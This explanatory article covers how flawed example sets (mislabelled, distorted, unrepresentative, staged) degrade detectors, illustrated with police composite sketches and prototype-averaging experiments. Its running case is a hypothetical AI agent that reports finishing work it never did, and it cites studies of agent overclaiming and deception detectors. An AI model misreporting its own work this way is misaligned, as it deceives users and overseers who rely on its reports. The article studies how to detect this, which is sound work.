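# When the reference examples that define a target are themselves poor

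## What does it mean to define a target by examples, and what makes an example poor?

A detector is a program that decides whether a case belongs to some category, such as spam emails, posts that break a platform's rules, or chatbot replies that contain a lie. That category is the detector's target. Developers can specify a target by writing down what counts, but very often they collect reference examples instead, some inside the target and usually some outside it, and the system works out what separates them. In AI safety work, these examples tend to be few, and people gather them from whatever is available, such as complaints, tests, and invented dialogues. Some are therefore wrong, unusual, or not quite real instances of the target, and what the detector ends up finding depends on which of these problems the examples have.

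People define targets by examples mostly because full definitions are hard to write. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's, and reviewers who work from such a policy still disagree about individual posts. The paper compares the choice between rules and examples to the choice between civil law, which is based on written codes, and common law, which is based on earlier rulings. Examples are also easier to revise. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, describe a moderation system for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that uses a library of past decisions. When the policy changes, staff relabel the affected cases without changing the models.

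### Where the examples come from

A *seed set* is a small initial collection of labelled examples that developers use to build a detector or a larger training set. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes the second use, in which people supply the seeds, a language model generates many more cases from them, and the developers train a small safety classifier on the result. Any oddity in the seeds can then appear in thousands of generated cases.

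Other examples are *flagged outputs*, meaning model outputs that a user, reviewer or filter has marked as violations. They are attractive because they come from real use. But a flag shows only that a person or filter objected, and violations that went undetected are missing from these examples.

Instead of waiting for complaints, developers can collect *red-team samples*, which people or models produce by deliberately trying to provoke the forbidden behaviour. Anthropic used such samples for classifiers that screen its models' inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) warns that weak attack examples may make a classifier worse, so developers should check that each generated attack draws a harmful answer from a model that lacks the usual refusals.

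Examples can also define a target without any training. A developer puts them in the prompt of a general-purpose language model, which uses them to judge new cases. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes a version in which the prompt contains the policy text and examples of both violations and non-violations.

Probes depend on examples more completely than prompted models do. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest form. If a text has $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model's activation at token $j$ is the vector $x_j$, the probe's raw score is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j w \cdot x_j$. Training finds the weights $w$ (and a constant offset) that best separate the labelled texts. The formula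 has no place for a written definition, so the probe learns about the target only from labelled conversations, which are scarce for the behaviours that developers most want to monitor. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) describes the standard recipe, which is to have another language model write them. In Checkervarty's simplest version, that model receives a definition and a single hand-written contrastive example.

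### Ten flagged transcripts

Suppose a team runs an AI assistant that works on its own for long stretches, opening files and running commands, and then reports back. Some users complain that it reports work it never did, so the team wants a detector for replies in which the assistant falsely claims to have finished a task. The team starts with ten flagged transcripts, each containing the user's request, a log of the assistant's actions and the final reply.

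The team is imaginary, but Anthropic and OpenAI both audit their models for overclaiming, as Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Their definition will serve for the ten transcripts. An agent overclaims when it reports work in its final reply that its own transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. Applying this definition doesn't require guessing what the assistant intended or judging whether its work was any good.

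Even with such a precise definition, the team needs examples because applying the definition is laborious. Someone has to pick out each claim from a chatty reply ("I've gone through the repo and tidied everything up") and compare it with what may be thousands of lines of log. The team wants something easy enough to run on every reply and is using the ten transcripts to build it, but the transcripts have problems.

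A user flagged transcript 3 because a new login page still did not work. The assistant had replied that it ran the test suite and that all the tests passed. According to the log, both claims were true, but the tests didn't cover the login page. The reply is disappointing but true, so transcript 3 is *mislabelled*. The team can also mislabel a reply as "honest" only because no user complained. Automatic labelling can cause errors too. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, sorted the closing messages of failed customer-service runs partly by stock phrases such as "successfully" and "all set", and then had people check a sample. Phrase-matching is fast, but "successfully" can describe the one step that did work.

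Transcript 5 has the right label. The assistant said it had updated twelve configuration files when it had updated nine. But the original recording is gone, and a support worker retyped the exchange from memory. The reply now reads "Everything is 100% complete and fully verified!", which the assistant never wrote. This example is *distorted* because it shows the right thing inaccurately. A police composite, a picture of a face built from a witness's memory, can have the same flaw if it shows the right suspect with the wrong nose. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) likewise criticizes existing safety datasets for relying heavily on synthetic pictures, often blurry ones that lack the cultural detail of what people really post.

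The collection is also *unrepresentative*, meaning that its range or proportions differ from those of the target as it occurs in use. Seven of the ten transcripts concern software tests, mostly tests that the assistant never ran, which users catch easily because they run the tests themselves. None concerns a long document review in which the assistant skipped a third of the files, because a user would have to reread everything to find out. The transcripts about unrun tests may all be genuine, so the team cannot find this problem by checking transcripts one at a time and has to know something about the cases it does not have.

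Nine of the ten replies (all but the retyped one) end in a list with green tick marks. The version of the assistant in use that month put ticks in every summary, honest or not. But the team took its honest replies, used for contrast, from a later version that no longer did this, so in the team's data a tick is a nearly perfect sign of a false claim. Here the examples are *marked by a shared irrelevant feature*, which does damage because the honest replies lack it. A detector could have gained nothing by looking for ticks if the honest replies had carried them just as often. Machine-written examples are prone to this problem because they often come out too clean, with uniform grammar and everything spelled out. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes the result as a classifier that learns traces of how the data was generated instead of the safety policy.

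Finally, the team was short of cases, so it made transcripts 9 and 10 itself. An engineer told the assistant to act as though it had finished a database migration and to report success. Such an example is *staged*, meaning that someone made it by instructing a person or a model to act out the target behaviour. The reply contains the right sort of false sentence, but the assistant was following instructions, and the engineer who gave them was not misled. This may hardly matter for a detector that reads only the text of replies, but it might matter a lot for a probe, since playing a part and misreporting one's own work may not look alike inside the model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) raises the same doubt about deception in general, because it is unclear whether a model that plays a deceptive character on request has any intent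 to deceive or simply goes along with the fiction.

(A red-team sample need not be staged. If a tester hands the assistant a tediously long job and waits to see what it reports, any false claim that follows is the assistant's own.)

One example can have several of these flaws. Transcript 9 is staged and has the ticks. It is also distorted, because the engineer asked for a "very confident" report and so the wording is more extravagant than in the assistant's usual false claims. A strict reviewer might also call it mislabelled, arguing that a pretence the user ordered is not a false claim to that user. Fixing one flaw does not fix the others. For example, the transcript would be just as staged if its wording were toned down.

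### How to tell whether a detector works

A *classifier* is any program that sorts cases into classes. It usually begins by turning each case into a list of numbers, its features. With two features, say the length of a reply and the number of ticks in it, every reply becomes a point on a flat map. Real systems use hundreds or thousands of features, too many to picture, but cases with similar features still lie close together in this *feature space*. Lu and colleagues' Xiaohongshu system places a new post in the space and looks up the nearest past cases (sixteen in the configuration they describe). Each one that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own label, and the label with the most votes wins. A mislabelled case therefore adds a wrong vote for posts that land near it.

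Most detectors produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and people choose a *threshold*, the score above which the system acts. The spam filter in Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, for example, acts by moving the email to another folder. The right threshold depends on which mistakes are worse. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes are designed to detect attempts to misuse Google's Gemini models for cyberattacks, gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests.

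Say the team runs its finished detector on 1,000 new replies, and people then check every one of them against the logs.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False completion claim | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest reply | 38 | 912 | 950 |

The 38 honest replies that the detector flagged are *false positives*. The 10 false claims that it didn't flag are *misses* (many papers call them false negatives). *Recall* is the share of actual cases that the detector finds, here 40 of the 50 false claims, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of honest replies that it flags, here 38 out of 950, or 4%. Nearly half of the 78 flags are still wrong, because honest replies are so much more common than false claims. Lowering the threshold can catch some of the misses, but it also produces more false positives.

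All of these figures depend on the threshold, so researchers often report one that does not, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector gives a random false claim a higher score than a random honest reply. The table contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the detector ranks 42,750 of them correctly, ignoring ties. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC will still miss most of the false claims if the threshold is set too high.

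All of these numbers also depend on the test replies' labels and where the replies came from. If the team had tested on replies left over from its original collection, where the false claims had ticks and the honest replies had none, a detector that only looked for ticks would have scored very well.

### When the concept is vague

A label can be open to dispute even when nobody has made an error. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research group Transluce, includes a long rubric for judging whether a coding agent has "oversold" its work. In one worked case, the agent added a link to a website's menu, deployed the code, and listed the link under "Verified working". It had not seen the link, because the page was behind a login. But it had written the code, the deployment had succeeded, and the neighbouring items on the list had been verified. Transluce counts this as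 overselling but marks it a "tough call", because it expects repeated judgments of the case to differ.

One can tell this situation from a poor label by giving several careful judges the complete transcript and the definition. They would agree that the flag on transcript 3 was a mistake once they saw the log, so more careful labelling helps there. They might never agree about the menu link, because the concept itself has no clear boundary at that point and somebody has to decide where to put one.

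Different groups draw the line differently. Smyth and colleagues separate an explicit false claim from an omission, where the agent leaves files unread and doesn't mention it. They call both misleading but count only the explicit false claim as an overclaim. Advani put messages that fit neither pattern, or both, into an "ambiguous" class. *BELLS-O* (2026) left out the hard cases, restricting a content moderation test set to clearly harmful and clearly benign items. This gives clean labels but makes the set unrepresentative, since real traffic is full of borderline items.

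An example can also become wrong when the definition of the target changes. In the dataset that Lu and colleagues built, 10,000 of the 50,000 posts received a different label after a change of policy. A detector that still relied on the old labels would have had 10,000 wrong examples, none of them caused by careless labelling.

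## What do police composite sketches show about searching from a poor likeness?

A police composite is a reference example made from scratch. When the police have no usable photograph of a face that a witness saw, an artist or a software operator turns the witness's memory into a picture to search with. Composites belong with transcript 5, the exchange that a support worker retyped from memory, because they show the right thing inaccurately. Psychologists have been measuring the effects of that inaccuracy since the 1970s. They choose the face for each experiment, so they know exactly whom the picture should lead to, while the builders of a detector seldom know their target that precisely.

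### From a memory to a picture

The oldest way to make a composite is to sit the witness down with an artist. *Forensic Facial Composites* (Frowd, 2021) describes how the two first settle the spacing of the features and then add detail, sometimes using a catalogue to help the witness choose. Police forces later adopted kits that required no drawing. Identikit, popular in the United States, consisted of drawn features on transparent slides, which an operator stacked to make a face. Photofit, its British counterpart, had features that slotted into a frame. It had too few features to make every face, operators could not resize them, and the dark lines where the pieces met made the result harder to recognise.

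Computer programs such as the British E-FIT got rid of the lines. The E-FIT operator interviews the witness and enters the description by choosing from lists of terms for each feature. According to Pike, Brace and colleagues (2019), in *Advances in Facial Composite Technology*, the program then shows a first greyscale face, which the witness improves by, for example, trying other noses or moving the eyes apart. The witness sees each feature within a whole face but still has to judge features one at a time, which is not how people normally recognise each other.

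Whole-face (or "holistic") systems try to avoid this. One of them, EFIT-V, starts from a database of faces. A statistical method called principal components analysis finds the main ways in which entire faces in the database differ from one another, and the program can then build a face as

$$f = \bar{f} + \sum_k a_k e_k,$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average face, each $e_k$ is one of those patterns of difference (an *eigenface*), and the weight $a_k$ is the amount of that pattern in this particular face. Changing one weight changes the whole face, making it longer, say, or older. The witness never handles the weights. The program shows nine faces, the witness picks the one most like the offender, and the program makes nine more that resemble the choice. By the tenth grid the faces look much alike. EvoFIT, another system of this sort, shows eighteen at a time. (Such a program can build any face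 only if its database represents the whole population, so a narrow database limits even a witness with a perfect memory.)

All of these methods depend on memory, and most also depend on verbal descriptions. Ellis, Shepherd and Davies (1980) had people describe unfamiliar faces immediately and then after an hour, a day or a week, and the descriptions contained less information after each longer delay. *The impact of forensic delay*, by Portch, Brown and colleagues, links this loss to a reduced ability to build a composite. In an experiment Frowd describes, operators built composites from descriptions that witnesses had given either immediately or 24 hours after seeing the face. The rate of correct naming was nine percentage points lower for composites based on the later descriptions.

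Then an artist who has never seen the suspect has to interpret the witness's words and decide how far to take descriptions like "horse face" or "bug eyes". The sketch also has to be complete. If the witness doesn't remember the jaw, the artist has to supply one, and nobody who looks at the sketch later can tell that it came from the artist. The support worker who retyped transcript 5 filled a gap in the same way, with "100% complete and fully verified".

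The software seems to be a smaller part of the problem. Pike and colleagues point to evidence that a skilled operator who already knows a face can produce a good likeness of it with a feature system. Witnesses can't break their memory of a face into parts and describe them.

Composites also tend to be least accurate in the features that matter most to someone who could name the offender. People recognise a familiar face mainly by its eyes, brows, nose and mouth, but witnesses are usually strangers to the offender, and strangers are better at reproducing the hair and outline.

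### How often people recognise a composite

In 2005 Frowd and others settled on a test that closely follows police practice. A participant looks at an unfamiliar face, often for a minute, and hours or days later describes it to a trained interviewer and builds a composite. People who know the face then see the composite and try to name the person. The test relies on naming because someone who sees a police appeal in a newspaper has no photograph to compare the composite with, though it would be easier to ask judges how well the composite matches a photograph.

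The table gives average results from several experiments that Frowd reports. The faces and the participants differed, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| System | Time between seeing the face and building it | Composites correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| Photofit | 3–4 hours | 6.2% |
| Police artist | 3–4 hours | 9.2% |
| E-FIT and PRO-fit (similar feature systems) | 3–4 hours | 18.0% |
| E-FIT | 2 days | 0% |
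| PRO-fit | 2 days | 1.3% |
| FACES (a feature system popular in the US) | 2 days | 3.2% |
| Police artist | 2 days | 8.1% |
| EvoFIT, early version | 2 days | 11% |
| EvoFIT, hair blurred, with whole-face adjustments | 2 days | 24.5% |
| EvoFIT, hair hidden, new interview, side-on viewing | 1 day | 73.8% |

The two-day rows are closer to police work, where the delay is usually at least a day or two. Frowd, Erickson and colleagues (2015) pooled 23 studies in *A decade of evolving composite techniques* and found that longer delays reduced the number of both correct and wrong names. They take this to mean that the faces had become more generic and no longer looked much like anyone. A generic composite mostly wastes time, but one that happens to look like a particular innocent person can do real harm.

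EvoFIT's initial figure of 11% was poor, but two changes more than doubled it. The designers blurred the hair, ears and neck in the grids so that witnesses would focus on the inner features, and they added sliders that make the whole face look older, heavier or healthier. Hiding the outer features completely until late in the process worked even better.

The interview mattered about as much as the software. In the revised interview, the witness describes the face as usual, spends a minute silently thinking about the person's character, and then rates the face on seven qualities such as masculinity and health. This raised correct naming of composites made with an ordinary feature system from 8.6% to 41.2%. The added steps seem to have helped witnesses recognise the right features on the screen, although they gave witnesses no new information about the face.

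Improvements did not always transfer, though. When witnesses had the ordinary interview and then built the inner features first on a feature system, people correctly named only 7.3% of the composites. When witnesses had the revised interview and used the same building method, people correctly named 79%. Frowd's explanation is that describing a whole face and then building only the middle of it divides the witness's attention.

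Covering part of a finished composite can help too. Adding sunglasses to hard-to-name composites made them easier to name, apparently because badly drawn eyes did more harm than no eyes. Adding a hat helped in another study. A guessed detail is not always better than a missing one, and this seems to be true even for the eyes, which matter so much for recognizing a person.

The pooled analysis estimates, from 6,464 naming attempts, that EvoFIT has a more than fourfold advantage over feature systems and artists. This estimate calls for some caution because Frowd co-wrote a 2004 paper on EvoFIT, and all 23 studies came from four British universities connected with this line of research. EFIT-V had only one suitable test, which found 20% correct naming after a short delay, and the analysis left it out. Pike and colleagues, working elsewhere, asked three people who knew the targets to rate composites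 out of ten. EFIT-V averaged 5.0 and the older E-FIT 4.1. These ratings support the view that whole-face systems are better, but they can't confirm a fourfold gain in naming because they only measure likeness.

Police trials of EvoFIT give some support from outside the laboratory. In Lancashire and Derbyshire, officers made 87 composites, and police arrested the person named from the composite in 23.4% of cases. In a later trial in Humberside, where the outer features were hidden, the arrest rate was 60%. However, an arrest doesn't establish that the likeness was right. One in seven of the Humberside composites led to a name, an arrest and a conviction.

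### Searching a photograph database with a drawing

Newspaper appeals are slow, so police have also tried giving composites to a *face matcher*, a program that turns each picture of a face into a list of numbers and ranks the photographs in a database, or *gallery*, by how close their numbers are to those of the search picture. At least half a dozen American police departments have permitted such searches. Officers review a list of candidates, not just the top one, so researchers often report the *rank-200 retrieval rate*, the share of searches in which the right person is among the first 200.

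Klum, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Sketch Based Face Recognition*, tested how often FaceVACS, a commercial matcher made by Cognitec, placed the right photograph among its top 200 results from a gallery of 10,000. It did so for 4.1% of forensic artists' sketches and 6.7% of composites. Picking 200 photographs at random would succeed 2% of the time. Cognitec has promoted its software to police for identifying people from sketches, among other uses.

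Grother and Ngan (2014) ran a larger test for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which the right photographs were mixed in with 640,000 others. Across five matchers, the right person was missing from the first 50 candidates in 73% to 82% of searches. They concluded that "sketch searches mostly fail." Yet roughly three to six times as many searches succeeded as in the 2013 test, even though the gallery was 64 times as large and the candidate list a quarter as long.

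This is probably because NIST's artist drew each sketch while looking at the photograph, which is why Grother and Ngan treat their accuracy figures as a best case. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different matchers and different pictures. Still, it suggests that most searches fail when a photograph is turned into even an accurate drawing, and that most of the rest fail when the sketch is drawn from a witness's memory.

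These figures are old for face recognition software. By 2018, NIST had reported massive improvements in automated face recognition, and matchers have kept improving. But NIST measured those gains on photographs and did not list sketches among its image types. A stronger matcher should do better with an accurate drawing, because the drawing contains the information needed for a match. With a witness's drawing, it may only get better at finding whoever looks most like the drawing, even if that is not the person the witness saw.

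*The FaceSketchID System* (Klum, Han and colleagues, 2014) describes a matcher built specifically for composites and tested on 265 drawings from real cases, with a gallery of 100,000 mugshots. In some of the failed searches, the wrong face that ranked first resembled the sketch more than the true person did. An engineer can do little to fix such a search, because the matcher compared the faces well and the sketch was a poor likeness.

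The same study found mixed results on whether a matcher should learn from drawings made in real cases or from accurate drawings. Drawings from real cases contain the mistakes that witnesses actually make, which should help, but the results may be mixed because those mistakes vary too much. Training on a drawing whose nose is too wide may teach the matcher to ignore noses, and the next witness may get the nose right and the chin wrong. Accurate drawings at least show reliably how pencil lines correspond to a face. On this evidence, it is not safe to assume that a matcher should be trained on flawed examples just because it will later be given flawed ones.

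### What a reviewer can check

Police departments generally treat a face matcher's results as leads, and an officer reviews the candidates before anyone acts on them. This review can be a good safeguard when the search starts from a clear photograph, such as one from a shop's camera, because the officer can notice that a candidate has the wrong ears. When the search starts from a sketch, the officer can only compare each candidate with the sketch, which the matcher has already done. If the witness remembered a broad nose and the offender's nose was narrow, the officer will reject the offender and keep a man with a broad nose, and checking more carefully will only make this mistake more certain.

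New York detectives faced a milder version of the problem in April 2017. They had a blurred, partly hidden camera image of a man who had reportedly stolen beer from a shop, and the matcher found nothing useful. One detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a good photograph of Harrelson instead. From the candidates it returned, they chose one who seemed to match the man in the original image, and police later arrested him. The photograph was a very poor likeness by any normal standard, since it showed a different person, but the detectives could still compare the candidates with the camera image, which someone who starts from a witness's sketch can't do.

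The same police department has also edited photographs before searching with them. Detectives have pasted in a closed mouth or open eyes from other people's pictures, and have copied half of a face to make the missing half. The matcher scores the resulting picture without separating the parts that came from the suspect, so an image might contain only 60% of the suspect's face and still produce a candidate with a 95% confidence score. The score measures only how well two pictures match, so an officer can't use it to judge whether the edited picture is accurate.

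Making a composite look more like a photograph raises the same difficulty. Vigilant Solutions, a company that sells face recognition to police, has marketed tools for turning an artist's drawing into a "proxy image" for searching. Image generators can now produce skin, shadows and individual hairs from a rough sketch. The result may suit a matcher that learned from photographs, but nobody remembered those details. The generators also remove the pencil lines, which remind a reviewer that the picture is somebody's impression.

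Reviewers' expectations also affect how much resemblance they see. Charman, Gregory and Carlucci (2009), in *Exploring the Diagnostic Utility of Facial Composites*, found that people who believed a suspect was guilty saw a closer resemblance between the suspect and a composite. This could easily become circular in an investigation. A man who becomes a suspect because he looks like the composite could seem more likely to be guilty because he is a suspect, and then look even more like the composite.

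*Does constructing a facial composite affect eyewitness memory?* (Tredoux, Sporer and colleagues, 2021) recounts the case of Kirk Bloodsworth, whom American police arrested largely because he resembled a composite of a suspected child murderer. He received two life terms and spent nine years in prison before his exoneration. The paper also cites figures from the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. Of 367 cases, 69% involved a mistaken eyewitness, and 27% of those involved a composite sketch. Tredoux and colleagues warn that one can't infer from such cases that the sketches caused the convictions. The collection contains only wrongful convictions, so it doesn't show how often police used a sketch and got the right person.

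A match from a poor sketch has to be checked against evidence that does not come from the sketch, such as a fingerprint or a phone record. The New York department's guide required "additional investigative steps" before an arrest but did not specify how many, or how independent of the face search they had to be. In one case, police put a man in a lineup solely because of a search result and arrested him after a witness picked him out.

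### Does making the picture spoil the witness's memory?

Only the witness can compare a candidate with a memory of the actual face. If building a composite overwrote that memory, it would damage the police's best means of correcting the composite.

Wells and colleagues reported in 2005 that building a composite made people much less likely to identify the face later. Participants studied a face for three minutes while judging ten personality traits, and some of them then built a composite with the FACES software. When they viewed a lineup two days later, 84% of those who had not built a composite picked the right person, compared with 10% of those who had. Most of the composite group (58%) chose nobody. In a second experiment, which used a film, 60% of those who had not built a composite picked the right person, compared with 18% of those who had.

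The finding was influential, and a draft police policy in Wisconsin warned that making a composite could harm a witness's ability to identify the offender. This was plausible because a witness might confuse the composite with the offender's face, or might find making the composite so hard that they lost confidence and became reluctant to choose anyone.

Pike and colleagues tested whether the effect would appear under conditions closer to those of an investigation. Their 245 participants watched a video of a staged theft, came back about two days later, and either built a composite with E-FIT, built one with EFIT-V, or only gave a description. An average of 20 days later, they looked at a lineup of nine people. When the thief was in it, 65% of the E-FIT group, 73% of the EFIT-V group and 61% of the description-only group picked the right person. When the thief was absent, 61%, 65% and 58%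 respectively were correct in picking nobody. None of the differences was statistically significant, and in a further test any relationship between building a composite and the lineup result was negligible by the researchers' standard.

Tredoux and colleagues then pooled 23 studies with 2,276 participants. Building a composite had no significant effect on correct choices, and the two experiments by Wells and colleagues were outliers. Without them, the odds of a correct choice were almost identical with and without a composite (an odds ratio of 1.01, where 1 means no difference). An unpublished close replication of the 2005 experiment found that 98% of people who had built composites chose correctly, compared with 100% of those who had not. Tredoux and colleagues could not explain the original result, but they think effects of that size may be implausible.

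A small effect is still possible, because the 95% confidence interval around the ratio of 1.01 runs from 0.73 to 1.40. On average, about 66% of witnesses in these studies chose correctly without making a composite. From that baseline, the interval allows for between 59% and 73% among those who made one. Many of the experiments also used older systems and delays of minutes, so they are an imperfect guide to how a frightened witness would do after several weeks. But the claim that composites ruin memory rests almost entirely on one paper, and the rest of the evidence doesn't support it.

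Seeing the wrong real person may be much more harmful. In an online experiment reported in *Digital Detectives* (Elphick, Philpot and colleagues, 2021), 285 participants watched a video of a theft. Some then looked for the thief on an invented social media site, where a lookalike had a profile but the thief did not. A week later, 11% of this group picked the thief out of a lineup that contained him, compared with 45% of people who had not seen the site. When the thief was not in the lineup, the groups did not differ significantly. The study used only one thief and one lookalike.

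Tredoux and colleagues suggest that composites might be safer when they do not look like real faces, as most in their studies did not, because witnesses can easily keep them apart from their memory of the offender. If so, a photorealistic composite might be more dangerous than a crude one. The evidence for this is thin so far, and EFIT-V's fairly realistic pictures did no detectable harm in Pike and colleagues' experiment. Police who publish a composite should also consider witnesses who did not help make it, because Vredeveldt and Tredoux (2022) note that a published composite could influence what other witnesses remember, and that it often brings a deluge of tips.

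Witnesses are poor judges of their own composites. In Pike and colleagues' experiment, witnesses rated their composites 7.0 out of 10 on average, while people who knew the targets rated them 4.6, and the two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated (0.19). Yet 57 of the 83 witnesses who saw a lineup containing the thief identified the thief, so they remembered a good deal about the face that they had been unable to put into the composite. Their identifications were not fully reliable, since 30 of the 81 who saw a lineup without the thief picked an innocent person. In a real case, a suspect found through the witness's own sketch would probably be even harder to judge correctly, because police would have selected that person for resembling what the witness remembers.

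### Where the comparison with AI detectors holds

The nearest equivalent in AI is a system that searches for cases similar to one example. Suppose the team with the ten transcripts searched its records for replies like transcript 5. The search would favour loud, overconfident replies because the support worker made the wording loud. A better search program would only find loud replies more efficiently. If the team then asked a reviewer whether each result resembled transcript 5, the reviewer would approve the loud ones.

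A reviewer who has the log of the assistant's actions can check whether a claim to have updated twelve files is false, however enthusiastic its wording. Police rarely have a log of the crime, but developers often have something equivalent, at least for new cases, so they can judge a detector's results against the definition of the target instead of against the examples. Giving reviewers only the examples would waste that record and put them in the same position as the officer with the sketch.

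Like the witness at the lineup, a user who complained about the assistant may immediately recognise the same problem in a new transcript, even if they can't write a convincing example of it. The composite studies give a reason to ask people who encountered the original behaviour to choose between realistic cases, as well as to describe or invent them. The studies don't show that this would work equally well with transcripts, because the gains came partly from how people process faces.

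In most of these searches, the matcher had already been trained on other pictures of faces and the sketch was only the query, so a bad sketch spoiled one search without changing the matcher. When developers train a detector on their examples, errors in the examples become part of the detector and affect every later case. The training experiment in *The FaceSketchID System* is closer to that situation than the retrieval rates are.

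The comparison between sketches and detectors is weakest in what each has to find. A sketch is meant to find one person, so every departure from that person's face is an error, and averaging several witnesses' composites can bring the likeness closer because they were all trying to show the same face. A detector has to find a category whose members may look quite different. A false claim about running tests and a false claim about reading documents can both be perfect examples of overclaiming, and the differences between them are not errors. Ten accurate transcripts can therefore still leave out half of the category, and averaging them may even produce something that resembles none of them, like a composite made from ten different suspects.

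## How much damage does one wrong example do when there are only a few?

Averaging the examples is a standard way to teach a system a category from a handful of cases. It makes the damage from a wrong example easy to calculate, because each of five examples supplies a fifth of the average.

### Learning by averaging

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, developed the version that many later experiments use. It starts with a neural network that turns each example into a point in feature space, called its *embedding*. The researchers trained the network on many categories with plenty of labelled images, so that new images would tend to land near the average of their own category. The network can then handle a category that was not in its training data, given a few examples. The average of their embeddings is the category's *prototype*. For a class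 $c$ with examples $x_1, \dots, x_K$ and a network $F$, the prototype is

$$p_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} F(x_i).$$

A new case $x$ goes to the class with the nearest prototype:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_c \; d\big(F(x),\, p_c\big),$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance, usually the squared straight-line distance.

With two classes, the boundary lies halfway between the two prototypes, so the method makes the same decisions as a linear probe whose weights are the difference between the two averages. With only one example per class, that example is the prototype, and if it is wrong, the detector will detect the wrong thing.

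### One wrong example in five

Suppose the team with the flagged transcripts reduces each reply to a single number. Honest replies average −1 and false completion claims average +1, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With many correct examples, the prototypes are at −1 and +1 and the threshold is at 0. The detector wrongly flags honest replies that score above 0, more than one standard deviation above their average, which is 15.9% of them. By symmetry, it also misses 15.9% of the false claims.

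Now suppose that a fifth of the positive examples are really honest replies that somebody flagged by mistake. The expected positive prototype becomes

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6,$$

and the threshold moves to −0.2, halfway between −1 and 0.6. An honest reply now needs to be only 0.8 standard deviations above its average to set off the detector, so false positives rise from 15.9% to 21.2%. Misses fall from 15.9% to 11.5%, because a false claim has to be 1.2 standard deviations below its average to escape.

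The average of the two error rates barely changes, from 15.9% to 16.3%, so a team that tested on equal numbers of honest and false replies might not notice anything wrong. In real traffic, the change is a bad tradeoff. Among 950 honest replies and 50 false claims, the detector would raise about 50 more false alarms and catch about two more false claims.

Errors among the negative examples push the threshold the other way. If a fifth of each set is wrong, the prototypes move to −0.6 and +0.6, and the threshold returns to 0. But the gap between the prototypes shrinks from 2 to 1.2, so a smaller chance variation can cause the detector to make mistakes.

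With only five examples, chance has a large effect on the threshold. The figures so far are averages over all the collections the team might have gathered, but the team has only one. The average of five examples has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45. With five examples of each class, the threshold has a standard deviation of 0.32, which is more than the 0.2 by which the wrong example moves it. Even if all ten labels are right, the false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 35%. With one wrong positive example, the range is about 8% to 43%.

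The number of wrong examples also varies by chance. If each positive example has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, about a third of five-example sets contain no wrong examples and about a quarter contain two or more. Two wrong examples move the expected threshold to −0.4 and the false positive rate to 27%. With 500 examples per class, nearly all of this variation would disappear, but the threshold shift of 0.2 would remain.

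Real systems have many features, and the error in an average grows with their number. Anderson and Phillips (2025) explain in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* that if $d$ features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the average of $n$ examples typically lies about $\sqrt{d/n}$ from the true centre. For five examples and the 1,600 features in one of Snell and colleagues' experiments, the distance would be about 18. Features in a trained network tend to vary together, so the real error is probably much smaller, but five examples still give only a rough estimate of a class's centre.

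### An experiment with mislabelled photographs

Liang, Rangrej and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels*, measured the damage on MiniImageNet, a collection of 100 classes of object with 600 small photographs of each. They trained a four-layer network to extract features using 64 of the classes, then froze it. In each test they drew five classes the network had not seen in training, supplied a few labelled pictures of each, and had the method sort new pictures into the five classes. Guessing would get 20% right. To simulate labelling errors, they replaced some of the labelled pictures in every class with pictures from the other four. They ran 10,000 tests for each condition.

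The last column of the table gives the accuracy when the researchers removed the wrong pictures and averaged the rest.

| Pictures per class | Wrong ones | Accuracy, wrong ones kept | Accuracy, wrong ones removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 62.5% | – |
| 3 | 1 | 48.8% | 56.9% |
| 5 | 0 | 68.3% | – |
| 5 | 1 | 62.4% | 66.1% |
| 5 | 2 | 51.4% | 62.6% |
| 5 | 3 | 38.3% | 56.9% |
| 10 | 0 | 73.7% | – |
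| 10 | 1 | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| 10 | 2 | 69.2% | 71.8% |
| 10 | 4 | 59.5% | 69.3% |

A wrong picture misleads the method and also takes the place of a correct one. With two wrong pictures out of five, accuracy fell by 17 points. About 6 of those points came from having only three correct pictures, and about 11 from the misleading effect of the two wrong ones. That effect also caused nearly two-thirds of the loss with one or three wrong pictures. Three correct pictures alone worked as well as four correct ones and a wrong one.

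Each additional wrong example also does more damage than the last. With five pictures per class, the first wrong picture lowered the score by 6 points, the second by another 11 and the third by another 13. Each replacement brings the prototypes closer together, so more of the new pictures fall near a boundary.

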